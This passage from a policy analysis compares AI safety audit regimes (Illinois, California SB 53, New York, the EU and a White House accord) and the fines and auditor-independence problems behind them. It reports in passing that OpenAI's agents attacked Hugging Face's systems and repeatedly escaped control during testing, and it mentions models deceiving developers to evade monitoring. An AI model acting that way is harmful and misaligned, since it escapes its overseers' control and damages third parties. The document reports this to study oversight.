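Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Even the officials who enforce the law are entitled only to a redacted report, although the Act's confidentiality rules provide for cases where they hold a full one.

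The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe the auditor's methods and the information the auditor reviewed. These descriptions may be the most useful part for outsiders, because they give some basis for judging how likely the audit was to find a violation. The developer is not required to follow the auditor's recommendations.

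### What a $1 million fine deters

A developer that breaks its own framework, makes a false statement about it, or fails to get an audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue for these fines.

Under the earlier deterrence condition, a fine deters a violation only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least as large as the gain. An annual audit makes the probability of inspection 100%. The table shows the largest gain for which the maximum fine would still deter a violation, depending on what happens after the inspection.

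| | First violation | Later violation |
|---|---|---|
| The audit finds every violation and the state always wins the full fine | $1 million | $3 million |
| The audit finds half of the violations | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| The audit finds half, and the state wins the full fine in half of those cases | $250,000 | $750,000 |

Even if detection were certain, the first fine alone would deter only violations worth less than about $1 million. The smallest company that the audit rule covers takes in $1.4 million a day, and one with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million roughly every ten minutes. Revenue isn't the same as the gain from a violation, but a developer that skips a month of safety tests can start selling its model a month earlier.

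A developer that hired no auditor would also risk a first fine no larger than the cost of the audit it avoided, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. Only the fine for a second missed audit would clearly exceed that cost.

The Act does not specify how a court should count violations. If each skipped test or false statement counts separately, eight violations could cost a developer up to $22 million. That might deter a small developer, but a large one could gain more than that by releasing a major model early.

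### What the fine leaves out

The penalty in the deterrence condition includes everything a company loses when caught, not just the fine. Suppose a violation is worth $20 million to a developer and an audit has a 50% chance of finding it. To be deterred, the developer must stand to lose $40 million if caught. If the state fines it $1 million, the remaining $39 million must come from other losses.

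A bank or hospital that buys a model may be able to cancel its contract if the developer breaks its safety commitments. Insurers may charge more, and skilled staff may go to a competitor. A developer with valuable contracts could easily lose $39 million in these ways, but only if outsiders learn about the violation and consider it serious. A report that mentions "one material deviation" and redacts the details might cost the developer very little.

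False statements can also bring liability under other laws, which the Illinois Act leaves in place. In November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its monitoring and test environments and of breaking its internal policies. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

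The suit relies on the state's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), it seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of money improperly obtained, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The $2,500 penalties can add up because courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties, counted this way, against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. Giving up profits could matter even more to a developer, because it removes the entire gain from the violation.

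The case also shows how little outsiders may know before an investigation. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents (Xinhua). According to the complaint, the company otherwise answered subpoenas mainly with public information, its own blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

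Liability for false statements gives developers a reason to make vague promises, because a promise to "consider appropriate testing" is much harder to break than a promise to test every model before release. The Illinois Act lists ten topics that a framework must cover but sets no minimum standard for most of them. A developer can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

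### States that rely on disclosure

Illinois took much of its law from California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on the risks of new models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. SB 53 doesn't require audits. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

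California has no auditor, so it depends heavily on whistleblowers. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or violations, but its main protections cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of safety incidents. The Illinois Act has the same limit. An engineer in another role who discovers that a colleague has falsified a test would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under the Illinois definition, which closely follows California's, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get past monitoring also counts if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. There are no reports that OpenAI's agents injured anyone when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI might therefore have had no duty to report even that attack, unless the agents' deception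 met the second test. It probably had no duty to report many of the 80 incidents.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Levi and colleagues note that it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, as Illinois does, while California allows 15 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York doesn't require an independent audit either, but is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

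### Laws about the auditors

In September 2026, California passed two laws that regulate AI auditors instead of requiring audits. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations" that assess AI systems. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). It also bars anyone from offering or carrying out an AI audit without registering, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

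SB 813's author describes its framework as voluntary in a statement published by the California State Senate. The state must certify the first organisations by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The Illinois audit duty begins that same month, so developers looking for their first auditor may have few certified organisations to choose from. Since most large developers are based in California, the state's registry of certified organisations may in practice also determine who can carry out the Illinois audits.

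Virginia's HB 797 only directs a state commission to study how to license auditors and to recommend legislation, which the Transparency Coalition expects lawmakers to consider in early 2027.

As with accreditation, neither a registry nor a licence will reveal which auditors file false reports unless someone re-checks their audits.

### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators. If a model poses a systemic risk, the developer must also test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require an independent audit. A voluntary code of practice asks developers to use outside evaluators, with exceptions such as when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

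The European Commission has stronger powers than any US state. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model. Since August 2026, it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, and even a 10% chance of paying it would deter violations worth up to $150 million.

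This design prevents developers from choosing their own examiners. But the Commission evaluates a model only when documents have proved insufficient or it has reason to investigate a systemic risk. Most developers may therefore go years without an evaluation, and outsiders can't treat the lack of one as evidence of compliance.

The table compares the main rules, along with the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House.

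| | Who picks the checker? | What can the checker see? | When? | Who learns the result? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Developer | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Yearly from 2028 | Public and state, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 53 | No audit required | State receives reports and summaries | At release, quarterly and after incidents | Public, but internal-use summaries are confidential | $1 million |
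| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | State receives reports and summaries | Similar to California, from 2027 | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Commission | Documents, the model and possibly its source code | When the Commission asks | Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | Developer | Not specified | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | Board committee | None |

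### Does any law allow surprise checks?

None of the enacted US laws in the table provides for an unannounced check of a frontier developer. The Illinois Act contains no inspection power. State officials can read reports, ask questions and go to court, but a developer that receives a subpoena knows what they are looking for.

The Commission can't evaluate a model without warning either. It has to give reasons and a deadline when it requests access, and it can begin with an informal dialogue with the developer. The EU comes closest to allowing surprise visits in its rules on finished AI systems, such as chatbots. National authorities can make unannounced inspections of companies that sell these systems. When one company makes both the model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office has the same kind of powers over the system. In principle, it could use them to visit a developer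 unannounced, but only to check the product, not the company's training runs or internal models.

Surprise would matter less if developers had to keep records they couldn't alter later, as in the earlier example of hourly hashes. The Illinois Act requires developers to keep the audit report and the full versions of redacted documents, but doesn't list test logs or monitoring records among the records they must keep.

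### Bills that would go further

Members of the US Congress have put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. In California, lawmakers introduced the Assure Act on 7 December 2026.

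| Proposal | Who would check? | What else would change? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Third-party reviewers, alongside the new regulator | No binding federal safety standards | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Developers would be liable for some of the harm their models do; the government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |
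| Assure Act (California) | Outside auditors inside companies | State officials could halt training in an emergency | Introduced |

A top OpenAI executive supports the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In August, Germer (2026) called the act a meaningful step in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, but objected that it lacked truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. Germer argued that without those records, oversight begins too late. The same objection applies to Illinois.

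The SAFE AI Act would solve the payment problem most directly, because government evaluators don't depend on the developer for their next contract. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

The Assure Act would require something like the permanent evaluators at Anthropic. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the act would also extend California's rules to more companies and to model development. *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes a power to halt training, which could deter violations more than any fine in the table, since a month's delay can cost a developer far more than $1 million. Early reports don't explain who would choose or pay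 the auditors, so it is too soon to compare the bill with Illinois on auditor independence.

The Assure Act is part of a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Another bill would require developers to publish monthly reports on how they use their computing power, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026). Auditors could compare those reports with electricity bills and chip records to look for undeclared training runs.

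### What companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord. It calls for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use
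- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord's structure resembles the one that large banks use. Its last layer gives someone the job of making sure that repairs happen, a role the Illinois Act lacks. But the accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it morally binding.

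In December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month but set no date for finishing the work. They agreed to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee meeting by the same date (Stan). An auditor hired in December may therefore have no agreed standards to audit against for the first month. Even a limited AAL-1 audit takes several weeks, so the committee may have little to discuss at its first meeting.

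The pledge may still have some legal force. A company could face a claim like California's against OpenAI if it tells customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls when the auditor has barely started.

Some developers had already included outside reviews in their safety frameworks. Anthropic promised in its 2024 framework that a third party would review about once a year whether the company had followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that staff had written a risk report and that the right executive had approved it, but would not judge the substance of the company's decisions, including whether the report was correct. OpenAI promised in its 2025 framework to have outsiders test a model's dangerous abilities only if the company thought a release called for such tests, and if they were available and feasible.

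*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines how an outside party could assess whether a developer is following its safety framework. Such a review could improve compliance and reassure the company's board and outsiders. The main drawbacks are the cost, the risk of leaking sensitive information and the damage to the company's reputation if the findings are bad. Homewood and colleagues think companies can partly manage these drawbacks by borrowing practices from other industries.

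Reputational damage is part of why the review deters non-compliance. A developer that can keep bad findings private avoids most of the penalty, and nearly all of it if there is no fine.

Homewood and colleagues then compare options for six questions: who does the review, what evidence the reviewer uses, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what the reviewer discloses, how the findings affect decisions and when the review takes place. For each question, they propose a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A company can therefore start with a modest review and expand it, but it can also advertise a minimalist review as a comprehensive one, and readers need the answers to all six questions to tell the difference.

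### Light rules or box-ticking?

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* for starting with light rules. AI changes so fast that a detailed law may lock in the wrong safety practices, but waiting for better evidence leaves the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own practices and requires them to disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. At least one contributor to the paper has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

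The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. A law that required a particular test could therefore soon force auditors to spend time on something useless. Illinois refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but auditors of frontier AI have had little time to develop any.

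The opposite worry is that light rules encourage box-ticking. An auditor judging compliance with a vague framework will look for things that are easy to confirm, such as a signed form or a completed checklist, and the developer learns to produce them. PIP, the maker of the fraudulent breast implants, had paperwork that satisfied its auditors for years. Precise promises also give an auditor more to criticise than vague ones, so the more careful developer may get the worse report.

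Letting companies choose their own auditors adds to this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that AI safety claims still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they select. Under the Illinois Act, companies still select their assessors.

Much depends on whether legislators later strengthen light rules. California offers some encouragement. SB 53 became law without an audit requirement, and little more than a year later the state's lawmakers introduced a bill to place auditors inside companies. But the evidence behind the bill came largely from a cyberattack rather than from the disclosures SB 53 requires.

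Light rules also have to produce evidence about how well they work. From 2028, the Illinois reports will show how many deviations auditors found, but not how many they missed. The state could learn more by having a second auditor repeat one randomly chosen audit a year. If that cost $1 million and six developers shared it, each would pay about $170,000. Illinois could collect the money the way it already plans to collect the cost of administering the Act, by dividing it among large developers. Legislators would need to give the agency the power to order the second audit.
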